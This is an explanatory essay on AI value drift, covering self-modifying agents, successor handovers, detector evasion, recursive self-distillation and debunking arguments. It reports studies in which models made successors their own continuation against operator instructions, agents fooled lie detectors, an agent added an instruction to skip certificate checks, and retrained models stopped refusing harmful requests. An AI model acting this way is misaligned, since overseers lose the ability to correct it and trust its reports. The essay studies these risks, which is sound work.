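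The loss also can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is the value of earning a utility of 1 at every step forever.

When γ is 0.99, an agent can earn at most 100, so a tolerance of ε = 0.01 is only one ten-thousandth of the maximum. The table gives the largest possible losses for three of the agents, counted from the step in question.

| Agent, with ε = 0.01 | At step 1 | Near step 460 | Near step 918 |
|---|---|---|---|
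| ε-optimiser | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| ε-misaligned | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ε-ignorant | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that nearly matches the first row, using a chain of policies in which each selects the next. With these numbers, the policies act perfectly for 917 steps and then act as badly as possible forever. Measured at the start, the loss from this plan is 0.99⁹¹⁷ × 100, or just under 0.01, so an agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 may accept it.

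The loss in this example was in the plan from the beginning, and it looked small because it was far in the future. The errors don't compound. If each new version came within ε of the best plan when judged at its own step, the loss would never exceed ε. Self-modification can push the loss above ε because the first version chooses its successors by judging them from step 1, and a successor that seemed to meet the standard then may fall far short of it at step 918.

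Making the agent more careful helps little. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, cutting ε to a tenth delays the total loss by only about 229 steps. Making the agent more patient helps more. With ε at 0.01, an agent with γ at 0.9 could lose everything by about step 67, while one with γ at 0.999 could take about 11,500 steps to lose everything.

The misaligned agent's loss doesn't grow, because the agent chooses perfectly by its own slightly wrong standard. Everitt's theorem therefore applies to it, and it keeps its wrong utility function unchanged. At worst, it overrates a poor option by 0.01 and underrates a good one by 0.01, so it loses 0.02 at every step. Over the whole future this adds up to 0.02/(1 − 0.99), or 2.

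The two errors of 0.01 are in different units. The optimiser's error is measured in value over the entire future, out of a possible 100, while the misaligned agent's is measured in value at each step, out of a possible 1. The misaligned agent can therefore lose 200 times as much at the beginning. A tolerance of 2 for the optimiser makes the comparison fairer. The optimiser could then lose everything by about step 390, while the misaligned agent would still lose at most 2.

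The ignorant agent's possible loss doesn't grow either, but it is nearly total from the start. Tětek and colleagues show how a small mistake about probabilities can do so much damage. Suppose one bad event would end all future utility. A safe action never causes it, and a risky one causes it 2% of the time. The agent believes each action causes it 1% of the time, so it has no reason to prefer the safe one. If it always takes the risky action, it will lose about two thirds of the utility it could have had.

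Impatience can do as much damage. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would rather have 69 perfect steps followed by nothing than 69 empty steps followed by perfection forever. If the right discount factor is 0.999, that choice gives up about 87% of the maximum.

The misaligned agent has the wrong values, while the ε-optimiser has the right values but makes errors in acting on them. In this model, the second fault can be more dangerous, because a small error in choosing may let the agent replace itself with something that has entirely different values, whereas a small error in the values stays small. This supports Baker's view that one correct value doesn't protect an agent whose judgement is biased.

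However, this result is the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say it doesn't mean every such agent will do this badly. To lose everything at the rate the result describes, the agent has to choose the worst successor its tolerance allows, and a merely careless agent would have no particular reason to do that. Tětek and colleagues also assume that errors have a strict upper limit, and they expect the analysis to differ for agents whose errors are random and usually small.

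The growth also depends on discounting. If the designers care less about the distant future, the agent has lost only 0.01 by their own standard. The loss matters if they care equally about later years and added the discount factor only because planning without one was too hard. The model also assumes that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody outside can correct it. A company that tests each new version and can go back to the old one is in a better position.

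The bound applies to the average loss over everything the agent might observe, so a large loss can also occur in rare circumstances instead of the distant future. With the same numbers, the agent could, at the first step, adopt a policy of acting perfectly unless it makes a one-in-10,000 observation, and then acting terribly forever. The expected loss is again just under 0.01.

In their survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat both theorems as conditional results about idealised agents. They say it is still an open question whether goals and constraints persist when systems built on language models keep revising how they improve themselves.

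### What survives a handover

Baker describes several ways values could be lost when one AI builds the next. None of them requires the agent to discount the future or knowingly choose a bad successor.

In the first case, only widely useful traits survive. Training never weakened the first agent's tendencies to build tools and to think about its own thinking, because both help with almost any task. The agent therefore builds a successor, but doesn't design it to raise the old metric, which it never cared about. The successor has some of the same values, some altered ones and some new ones, such as caring about the agent that made it. After many rounds, Baker expects that tool-building, power-seeking and the pursuit of more intelligence will remain, because they are useful whatever an agent wants. Care for humans probably won't remain, since each successor will understand it a little differently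 and nothing outside a very powerful agent will correct the changes.

Suppose each of Baker's thousand values has a 90% chance of surviving each handover. After 20 handovers, about 120 are left. Now suppose a useful trait is just as easy to lose, but a successor that lacks it has a 50% chance of learning it again. In the long run, about 83% of successors will have it. So a trait that is lost as easily as the others can still outlast them if successors keep relearning it from experience.

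Omohundro would reply that a capable agent will notice its values changing and stop the change. Baker accepts that it might, but it might also mistake the change for moral progress, like the progress people see in their rejection of slavery, or notice the change and be unable to stop it, like an addict. Even an agent that wanted to pass on its values would need to know how to build a mind with those values, and human developers don't yet know how to do that reliably.

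Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested how well traits pass from one model to the next. They gave models one of seven traits, such as a superstitious belief in luck, a mystical tone or contempt for humanity. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the first model's answers, another fresh copy on the second model's answers, and so on. Traits mostly faded or stayed the same. With 250 or more examples per round, the mystical tone stayed fairly constant, and with enough data it lasted at least 20 rounds.

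Traits rarely grew stronger. In a version of the experiment where models learned from free-form documents, this happened in 12 of 270 trials. Whether a trait grew also depended on tiny details. Belief in luck grew when the first model was given 24 starting examples, but with 26 it nearly vanished by the sixth round. When it did grow, the models became less coherent, and one ended up answering almost entirely in emojis associated with luck.

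These results fit the part of Baker's story in which values fade, though they also suggest that enough data can prevent the fading. The experiment didn't test whether power-seeking would survive better than kindness, because it rewarded neither.

An experiment by Roesner and Kohno, described by Pu and colleagues, is closer to an example of a trait surviving because nothing selects against it. In their system, one agent repeatedly rewrites another and can also rewrite its own procedure for doing so. The researchers planted tasks in which websites used untrustworthy security certificates, and the first agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks. Skipping the check probably made little difference to scores on the clean tasks, so selection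 would not have removed the instruction. However, the instruction is a habit, and its inheritance doesn't show that a value would last.

Models that rewrite their own instructions don't clearly lose their gentler values. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) covers 54 runs in which models repeatedly revised the prompts that guide them. Three values appeared in most runs of every model, and all three were there from the first rewrite. The themes that models added later included adaptability, safety and care. Baker might have expected care to drop out. But these are values that the models wrote down, companies train models to talk about safety, and the models' weights never changed.

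Baker's next mechanism is that an agent may draw on different values when designing a successor than in its daily work. He says people care about fun, but when they write moral philosophy and have to justify every claim, they describe worlds without any. Similarly, an agent could be considerate in every conversation but leave consideration for others out of its plans for a successor, because writing a design document doesn't bring it to mind. This omission would be a bias by the agent's own standards, but it could still become a permanent feature of the successor's values.

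Baker claims that when one big decision settles everything, the agent is virtually certain to leave something out. A reader called Justis objects that a big decision can be easy, as when an all-powerful being asks whether it should destroy everything and one only has to say no. Baker replies that this is easy because saying no keeps other options open. It would be harder to decide whether to guarantee that humans will always exist if the guarantee came with a precise definition of "human" that seemed almost right. Designing a successor is more like the harder decision when the agent can't revise the design later. If the agent can revise it, it may get a chance to add what it forgot, provided the successor agrees.

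*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) shows that designing a successor can strongly bring out a preference. Given influence over a successor, the original models handed control of it to the operator 96% of the time and made it their own continuation only 4% of the time. Models trained to identify with their model family, a goal or a set of preferences made the successor their own continuation 43% to 48% of the time, against the operator's instructions. To do this, they often gave the successor their own idea of what it was.

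This fits Omohundro's argument better than Baker's, because the models tried to preserve their sense of identity. But the researchers had just trained that identity into them, and the models might not try as hard to preserve their other values. The original models' deference to the operator is reassuring, but it also means that the successor's values depended on the operator in those cases.

Finally, a few strong values may crowd out the rest. Baker suggests that the strength of shards may follow a power law, in which a few are very strong and most are weak. In people, for example, the impulse to avoid death is far stronger than the impulse to eat cake. If the strong values drive its design, the successor may inherit little else.

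How much this matters depends on how steep the power law is. If an agent has a thousand values and each one's influence is proportional to one divided by its rank, the top ten have 39% of the influence and the value ranked 500th has less than 0.03%. If influence falls with the square of the rank instead, the top ten have 94%. Baker offers only analogies for the power law, such as citation counts for scientists' papers, and nobody has measured it in a large model.

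A weak value can also survive among strong ones if it takes little to satisfy. Someone who cares mainly about their career and slightly about birds will still hang up a feeder. Weak values are most at risk when they conflict with strong ones or when the agent forgets them. One reader of Baker's essay, who has written about the stability of AI goals, thinks only an agent's most central value is likely to stay stable, and isn't sure even of that.

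Baker also worries that some values may depend on ways of thinking that a more intelligent successor would no longer use. A successor could inherit the consequences of its predecessor's mistakes, as newer models did when they took over GPT-4o-mini's investment fund.

### Drift that slips past the tests

Baker describes an AI that builds its successors without supervision. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal ask what happens if developers keep testing and correcting the system. They use the name "Alignment Drift Hypothesis" for the idea that an aligned system will eventually drift anyway.

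Clymer and colleagues imagine an agent with a long-term memory whose values shift as it learns. Developers correct it whenever their lie detectors go off. A corrected agent will eventually shift again, but one whose misalignment they can't detect stays as it is. Undetectable misalignment therefore becomes more common, although nobody selected for it.

They compare alignment to the heat in a warm pot. Heat concentrated in one place is a special arrangement, and random motion spreads it out. Alignment is also a special arrangement, so random changes should destroy it. But as they point out, misalignment that passes every test is a special arrangement too. For drift to go mainly one way, something has to make the two unequal. They suggest a *counting argument*, which makes three claims about the possible settings of a model's weights:

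1. Far more settings produce a covertly misaligned model than an aligned one that scores about as well.
2. Training can move from the aligned settings to the misaligned ones without passing through settings that score badly.
3. After many steps, a model is more likely to end up in a larger region, wherever it started.

All three have to be true, and Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of any of them. The second is especially doubtful. If a model could fool a lie detector only by damaging something it needs for its work, its score would fall as the damage began, and training would reverse the change.

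One simulation of how fast drift might happen starts with 10,000 aligned agents. Each has its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step, and some would be undetectable if they did. Developers remove the misaligned agents they can detect and replace them with aligned ones, whose drift probabilities and detectability match ones still present in the population.

The share of aligned agents fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because agents that drift quickly get caught quickly. After *n* steps, most of the remaining aligned agents take longer than about *n* steps to drift, so the share that drifts at each step is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. Adding this up gives

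$$\text{aligned share after } n \text{ steps} \;\approx\; A - c \ln n$$

where *A* and *c* are constants. Each doubling of the number of steps therefore costs about the same. If going from step 10 to step 20 cost five percentage points, going from 20 to 40 would cost another five, and it would take until step 10,240 to lose 50. The constant *c* depends on the agents the developers start with. When few of them were naturally stable, misalignment spread much further before drift slowed down.

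One small model of gradient descent has four adjustable numbers, including the system's alignment and how much a detector overstates that alignment. Training rewards good detector readings, and random changes occasionally lower alignment. When the detector registers a drop, training raises alignment a little but also makes the detector overstate it a little more, so the next drop is harder to detect.

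Those two numbers can have errors that cancel out. If the true alignment is 0.8 and the detector adds 0.2, the reading is perfect, so training corrects neither error. Alignment eventually fell to zero in this model, but not when Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty for distorting the detector. So a good test is one that an agent can't fool without getting worse at its job.

Their one experiment on real models was inconclusive. They trained LLaMA-3-70B on ordinary instructions that neither rewarded nor penalised alignment, then gave it scenarios in which it could protect itself by breaking the law or misleading people, for example by exaggerating how hard it is to build off-switches for AI. It drifted very little. Under the same kind of training, GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis does not predict.

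Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis is either wrong or harmless in practice. They note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero received no training in honesty or harmlessness, yet its written reasoning seems mostly benign. Most of the misalignment they had seen looked like characters learned from text or behaviour that training had rewarded, rather than goals a model had arrived at by chance. They add that many people keep roughly the same values for a decade, and that AI systems can work on better detectors. Still, they think drift could become harder to control if future models hide their values better and change more often.

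More recent work gives a stronger reason to worry about repeated training. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied a method in which a model teaches itself. The teacher is the model with extra text placed before its input, and the student is the same model without that text. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions, then becomes the next teacher.

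The experiment used 20 harmful requests, all of which the models at first refused or answered safely. The extra text was a harmless phrase such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". With "Excellent", the share of harmful requests that Qwen3 14B fulfilled on a separate test rose from 31% to 97%, and for Phi-4 14B from 26% to 94%. Before this training, neither phrase had made the models more likely to comply, so a developer who checked only the phrase's effect on the original model would have seen nothing wrong.

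The same thing happened, to a lesser degree, when the extra text came from a simulated user who praised the model for refusing. Qwen3's compliance rose to as much as 64%. Neither a plain instruction not to help nor training on randomly chosen harmless requests had this effect, although the researchers could find particular harmless requests that did. The problem was worse in larger models.

These figures are worst cases, because the researchers reported each model at the point in training where it scored worst for safety. The models also may not have gained any new values. One reader of the drift essay suggests that damage to a model's later training will mostly return it to how it behaved before that training, which would make it less coherent without giving it a harmful goal. A model that stops refusing could be an example, since it has lost a safeguard without showing a harmful goal.

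In these experiments, each round of training continued from the weights of the last, which seems to matter. Roe and colleagues found that traits reliably grew when they kept training the same weights to prefer the latest model's answers over the original's, but mostly stopped growing when they restarted from the original weights each round. Some growth was to be expected, since their training pushed the model away from its starting point every round. But a company could do something similar by accident if its users liked each new version slightly better because it was more flattering.

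Developers can also miss gradual changes if they compare each new model only with its predecessor. Suppose they reject any version that gives harmful answers more than one percentage point more often than the version before it. Fifty versions in a row could pass, and the last could give harmful answers 50 percentage points more often than the first. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for self-improving systems, measures each version against the first instead of the one before, so that changes from round to round don't mask a long-term trend.

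## When removing a bias also changes the values

Comparing each new version of a system with the original catches slow drift, but it also flags improvements. Developers want a more capable agent to reason better and make fewer mistakes. If an agent's values depend partly on its mistakes, correcting those mistakes may change what it cares about.

### Values tied to a way of thinking

Baker argues in *Value drift threat models* that if someone suddenly made him superintelligent, he could lose many of his values, because they are "intimately tied to my way of thinking". Set out as premises, the argument runs:

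1. Some of an agent's values are not stored as goals it could state. They consist partly of what it notices, remembers and reacts to.
2. Becoming much more intelligent changes what it notices, remembers and reacts to.
3. Whoever makes it more intelligent is aiming for intelligence and takes no special care of its values.
4. The agent will not realise in time which new thoughts endanger its values, unless someone has trained it to.

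Baker concludes that such an agent would probably lose more of its values than one with an explicit utility function, but he doesn't think the loss is inevitable. He says that just adding neurons to his brain might work if he could reflect well enough to stop the new ways of thinking from destroying what he used to care about.

*Ah Motiva 2* (2025) supports the first premise with the example of meeting an old friend. The meeting brings warmth, but this may soon fade without leading the friends to spend time together again, as they used to. Friendship therefore takes more than one emotion. The essay calls human values "diasystemic", meaning that no single piece of brain, concept or plan contains a whole value. It leaves open whether this would also be true of a more tidily built mind.

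Another example comes from *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, in which Oliver Klingefjord treats three ways of being honest as three different values. One honest person pays attention to how a statement feels and whether they can fully endorse it. Another considers whether listeners might take the words to mean something stronger than intended. A third backs up every claim with rigorous methods.

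The examples also show that the second premise is too broad. Learning statistics would make the third person better at their kind of honesty without changing the first person's. But if the first person were trained to stop consulting their feelings and instead calculate what listeners will believe, they might mislead people less often but would lose their own way of being honest. Whether that loss matters depends on whether the goal was accurate statements or that particular kind of care.

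Seth Herd, who has written about the stability of AI goals, suspects that language models' values are even more closely tied to how they think than people's are. People have brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working as they learn, so a kind ten-year-old rarely grows into a cruel adult. Herd argues that language models lack these mechanisms and that what we call their values are a kind of mental habit. If so, retraining a model's habits of thought could directly change its values. However, Huang found that models' ratings of moral choices stayed steady across many wordings, so some of these habits are fairly robust.

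### One bird or two hundred thousand

*Scope insensitivity* is a tendency to care little more about a large problem than a small one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity* describes a study in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds.

| Birds saved | Amount offered | Amount per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
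| 20,000 | $78 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.044 cents |

One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird, soaked in oil, and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. Nobody can picture 200,000 birds, so the number hardly affects what they pay. If so, people care about how many birds survive but misjudge the quantity. Another explanation is that they are paying for the satisfaction of having done their part. In that case, what they want doesn't depend on the number, so they haven't misjudged it.

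A reader of the essay suggests a third explanation. A person who would pay $100 to save ten swans can't pay a million dollars to save 100,000, so they may reasonably offer what seems a fair share of the total cost. Each group also saw only one number, so no individual gave inconsistent answers.

But a limited budget can't explain everything. In another study, people gave far more support to a health programme that would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees in a camp of 11,000 than to one that would save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. That preference is a mistake for anyone who cares only about the number of lives saved, but it may not be for someone who also cares about keeping a community alive, since the programme would save 41% of the smaller camp and less than 2% of the larger one.

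Suppose that a person's flat response to the birds is an error, and that we correct it so that every bird counts equally. If we keep the person's answer about 2,000 birds, each bird is worth 4 cents, and saving 200,000 is worth $8,000. If we keep the answer about 200,000, saving 2,000 is worth 88 cents. Both corrections remove the bias completely, but the first values each bird about 90 times as much as the second, and counting birds equally doesn't determine which correction is right.

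Yudkowsky would keep the stronger concern and multiply it. Many people who want to help others would agree, because they wish they cared more about distant strangers and rarely wish they cared less. That wish is a value too, and the correction has to take it into account. A correction that required only consistency could just as easily settle on 88 cents.

Someone could also refuse to have the bias corrected. One writer on LessWrong compares scope insensitivity with boredom. Few people would pay a hundred times as much to watch a film a hundred times as to watch it once, and nobody calls this an error. A person who never got bored might repeat one activity forever, and a person who felt every stranger's suffering in full might sacrifice everything else they value. The comparison is imperfect, because a film's value lies mostly in the viewer's experience, whereas rescuing one bird doesn't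 make drowning less bad for the next. But it shows that a response that levels off isn't always a mistake.

Scope insensitivity probably combines an error about quantity with a limit on how much people want to care. This somewhat supports Baker's argument, particularly its third premise. Correcting the error about quantity doesn't destroy a person's concern for birds, but a correction made without regard for that concern may preserve very little of it.

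### Better reasoning, different values

The most hopeful view is that reflection works like the better of the two corrections, removing errors and keeping what matters. Most people see the rejection of slavery this way. They think earlier societies were wrong, and that people came to see this by taking seriously suffering they had ignored. An AI that had faithfully preserved those societies' values would have preserved slavery too.

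Baker uses the same example of slavery to warn that an AI could mistake any change in its values for this kind of progress. He argues that people who inherit a change usually approve of it whether or not it was an improvement, so their approval is weak evidence that it was.

Herd worries that ordinary reasoning could lead a well-behaved model to reinterpret its goals. An assistant that does long tasks has to keep track of why it is doing each step. For example, it compares reviews to judge a product, and it judges the product because a user asked it to. The same useful habit could lead it to look for the reason it does what users ask. It might conclude that it follows suggestions in the text it reads, and that it can supply those suggestions itself. Or it might decide that avoiding harm matters most and that people must be forced to be safe.

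An agent with a clear goal would gain nothing by changing it. But Herd argues that goals stored in a network's weights are always somewhat vague, so a model has a good reason to work out what they are. In doing so, it may imagine situations unlike any in its training, such as running the world, where its habits may lead it to strange answers. Herd doesn't claim to know what a model would conclude. Training could make such reasoning rare, though in an agent with a lasting memory, one episode might be enough to change how it understands its goals.

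Reflection may also be biased. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, imagines a company that instructs its AI to act in humanity's best interests and trains it mostly on research tasks. Suppose the AI reflects and decides that humanity would be better off if the company slowed down. If it stops working to complain, it finishes fewer tasks, and the developers may treat the complaint as a bug. Training will therefore tend to favour an AI that reflects briefly and reaches the convenient conclusion. As in Baker's original argument, this error raises the score, and it affects the ability that is supposed to correct other errors.

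### When many values become one

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a more orderly way for reflection to change values. He defines value systematization as learning to see one's existing values as special cases of simpler and broader values. His clearest example is utilitarianism, where people start with many ordinary moral intuitions and come to care mainly about increasing welfare, a goal that explains many of those intuitions and settles conflicts between them.

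The process trades simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's word for keeping the values one already has. Someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only when it does good, and start lying whenever that is useful. They can lose the original value this way without making any mistake in reasoning. In an AI, curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of storing up resources might combine into a desire for power over the world. Ngo adds that the results can be good, as when concern for a few people grows into concern for many.

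Simplifying can also make an unrelated value look out of place. Suppose an agent has ten values and comes to treat nine of them as cases of preventing suffering. The tenth, a liking for games, now takes up a large share of what the agent has to represent, so dropping it would make the agent's values much simpler. This is close to Baker's observation that philosophers who have to justify everything end up describing worlds without fun.

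A critic in the comments asks why an agent would do this. If it values three things and a fourth summarises them, it can use the fourth as a shortcut and occasionally check that it still serves the original three. On this view, people's values drift because they forget which values were the originals and which was the shortcut, and an ideal agent would not.

Ngo replies that the original values often don't determine what to do. Someone whose moral rules conflict has no settled way to choose between them, and a broader principle provides one. He compares this with Darwin's theory, which changed what biologists meant by calling an organism well fitted to its surroundings. The critic answers that people with conflicting rules do choose in the end, so their values must already contain some way of weighing those rules.

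Each account could be true in some cases, but they suggest different remedies. If forgetting is the cause, a good record of the original values should prevent much of the loss. If the original values are too vague, an agent could still replace them even if it read the record every day. Ngo calls the idea speculative. He expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more capacity than brains and less need to simplify.

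### Can an agent guard its own values?

Alex Turner thinks that an agent with many values could protect the central ones. He imagines an AI that developers train to want diamonds, which lets him avoid defining human values. The AI earns its rewards near diamonds in many kinds of tasks, so its "diamond shard", the part of it that values diamonds, becomes the strongest. It also learns to predict its own behaviour, which requires learning when each of its values becomes active. Similarly, someone who wants pretzels only when they see them will wrongly predict what they'll do that evening if they forget there is a bag by the door.

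Once the AI understands itself this well, it can foresee which changes would make it care less about diamonds, and it rejects them for the same reason Omohundro's book-loving agent would. Turner adds that an AI could test a change on a copy of itself and go back to an earlier version if its values drifted. Eventually the shards active at the time agree on a single utility function, in what he calls a values handshake.

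Critics doubt that the desire for diamonds would survive the handshake. A reply in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* suggests that a strong diamond shard would vote against any agreement that led to no diamonds. That is a good answer if the shard is active when the agent decides and the agent can foresee the result. A value that consists of a way of paying attention is harder to protect like this, because the agent may not know it has the value until the value is gone.

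The story also gives little reason to expect an AI's weaker values to restrain it. Turner's AI has a weak shard for human approval, but it still kills everyone. He accepts this outcome because the exercise is only about diamonds, and he expects a similar story about human values to be harder to write.

In *The alignment stability problem* (2023), Herd calls Turner's approach as good an answer as anyone has, but he thinks it leaves out systems that must balance several goals and might end up with only one as they reflect and modify themselves. In the comments, he adds that guarding against sudden changes doesn't prevent slow, subtle drift over years of learning. Human experience is partly encouraging, since most people who gain or lose a religion still want to help others and change only their beliefs about how. But nobody has observed how values change in a person who lives for centuries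 or can rewrite their own brain.

### Arguments that undermine a value

Some arguments treat a value itself as a kind of bias. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain these arguments with a thought experiment in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Similarly, according to an *evolutionary debunking argument*, we have no good reason to trust our values, because they were shaped by natural selection, which doesn't track moral truth.

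Some of these arguments target all moral values, while others target only a few, such as selfishness, the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether any of them succeed. Dale and Saad point out that even an unsound argument can change an AI's values if the AI accepts it.

The bird example shows how hard it is to limit such an argument. People arguably respond to a single suffering creature because their ancestors lived in small groups, but evolution also shaped their concern for suffering creatures in general. If an AI dismissed the first response because of its origin and counted the creatures instead, it might go on to discard the concern for the same reason.

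Dale and Saad expect attempts to keep debunking arguments away from an AI to fail, because the premises are scattered throughout the data that a capable system learns from. The AI might also notice that the arguments were missing and infer that its developers were hiding something that would justify changing its values. Training it to accept only good debunking arguments has risks too. An AI that learned to reject prejudice because it comes from tribal instincts might also reject special concern for friends and family, which could have the same origin. It could then apply the same reasoning to its own values, since its developers deliberately shaped them.

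Responding correctly to these arguments wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe, but responding badly could make almost any powerful AI dangerous. Dale and Saad therefore prefer an AI that changes its values too little to one that changes them too much, and they want people to be able to correct it later. They propose, among other things, a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. An argument may persuade some members but not others, and if too few agree, the parliament does nothing.

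This would work badly where doing nothing is dangerous, such as when driving on a highway. It also depends on the members making different mistakes. Dale and Saad's example uses three copies of GPT-4 with different additional training, and such copies might share the errors that matter most.

### Three tests for drift

A rule that separates drift from correction would help. One candidate counts a change as drift if the earlier self would object to it, another if the later self objects, and a third if something other than a reason caused the change. The table applies all three to five cases.

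| Change | Would the earlier self object? | Does the later self object? | Did reasons cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A society turns against slavery | Yes, in many cases | No | At least partly |
| A new utilitarian starts telling useful lies | Yes | No | Yes |
| A ruler grows crueller while fighting for power | Probably | No | No |
| A man leaves his marriage after treatment for a sleep disorder | Probably | No | No |
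| An addict wants to stop and can't | Yes | Yes | No |

The test of asking whether the earlier self would endorse a change fails for slavery, because many slave owners objected to abolition. A commenter on Baker's essay defines drift more carefully as extending values to strange situations in ways the agent would not endorse if it consulted its current values in familiar surroundings. This rules out objections that come only from confusion, but a slave owner who is calm and at home could still object to abolition.

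Asking the later self whether it objects to the change works for the addict but not for the ruler, who no longer objects. Herd's example is Stalin. He guesses that Stalin became crueller as he competed for power and then justified the cruelty to himself.

Asking whether a person's values changed for reasons is not a reliable test. A friend of Herd's got divorced after starting to use a machine that treats sleep apnoea. He explained that he and his wife had both been sad and angry people when they married, and he no longer was. The change fails the test because the machine gave him no reasons to reconsider his marriage, but a rested person may be a better judge of their own life than an exhausted one. The test also wrongly accepts the utilitarian's loss of commitment to honesty, because that change happened for reasons.

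Combining the tests doesn't solve the problem. The ruler and the husband get the same three answers, although one change looks like corruption and the other like recovery. Abolition and the useful lies also get closely matching answers. Telling these cases apart requires a judgement about which values are worth having, and no test of how a change happened can provide it. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem when trying to infer values from behaviour.

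### Correcting a bias without losing the value

A developer therefore has to decide which values to keep before correcting anything, and describe them in terms of what the agent should do. For the hypothetical coding assistant, the gentlest correction is to show it how many bugs a beginner's tests miss. This doesn't change its weights, and the developer can withdraw the information if something goes wrong. A heavy penalty for every faulty program would change more, and might teach the assistant either to check properly or to avoid jobs from beginners.

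The person who would now pay 88 cents for 2,000 birds passes any test for scope insensitivity, so a developer should check more than whether the bias has gone. They should also test the value in cases where the bias plays no part. For honesty, the useful cases are those where a lie would do some good and nobody would find out. Ngo notes that an AI's behaviour might hardly change when a value becomes only a means to something else, so ordinary questions might not reveal the change.

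Developers should run some of these tests after the agent has had time to reflect. Dale and Saad warn that an AI that first encounters debunking arguments after release will predictably shift its values then, so developers need to see its response before release. They also need to see how it responds to Herd's question of why the assistant follows instructions at all. But if developers penalise every unwelcome answer, they create the pressure that Kokotajlo describes, and the agent may learn to report the conclusions they want.

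Herd has since come to favour building AIs that follow instructions over AIs that act on values of their own, at least at first. People could then notice a change and reverse it, so mistakes in removing a bias would be less permanent. But he recognises that this would leave competing people in control of very powerful systems, and those people's values can drift too.
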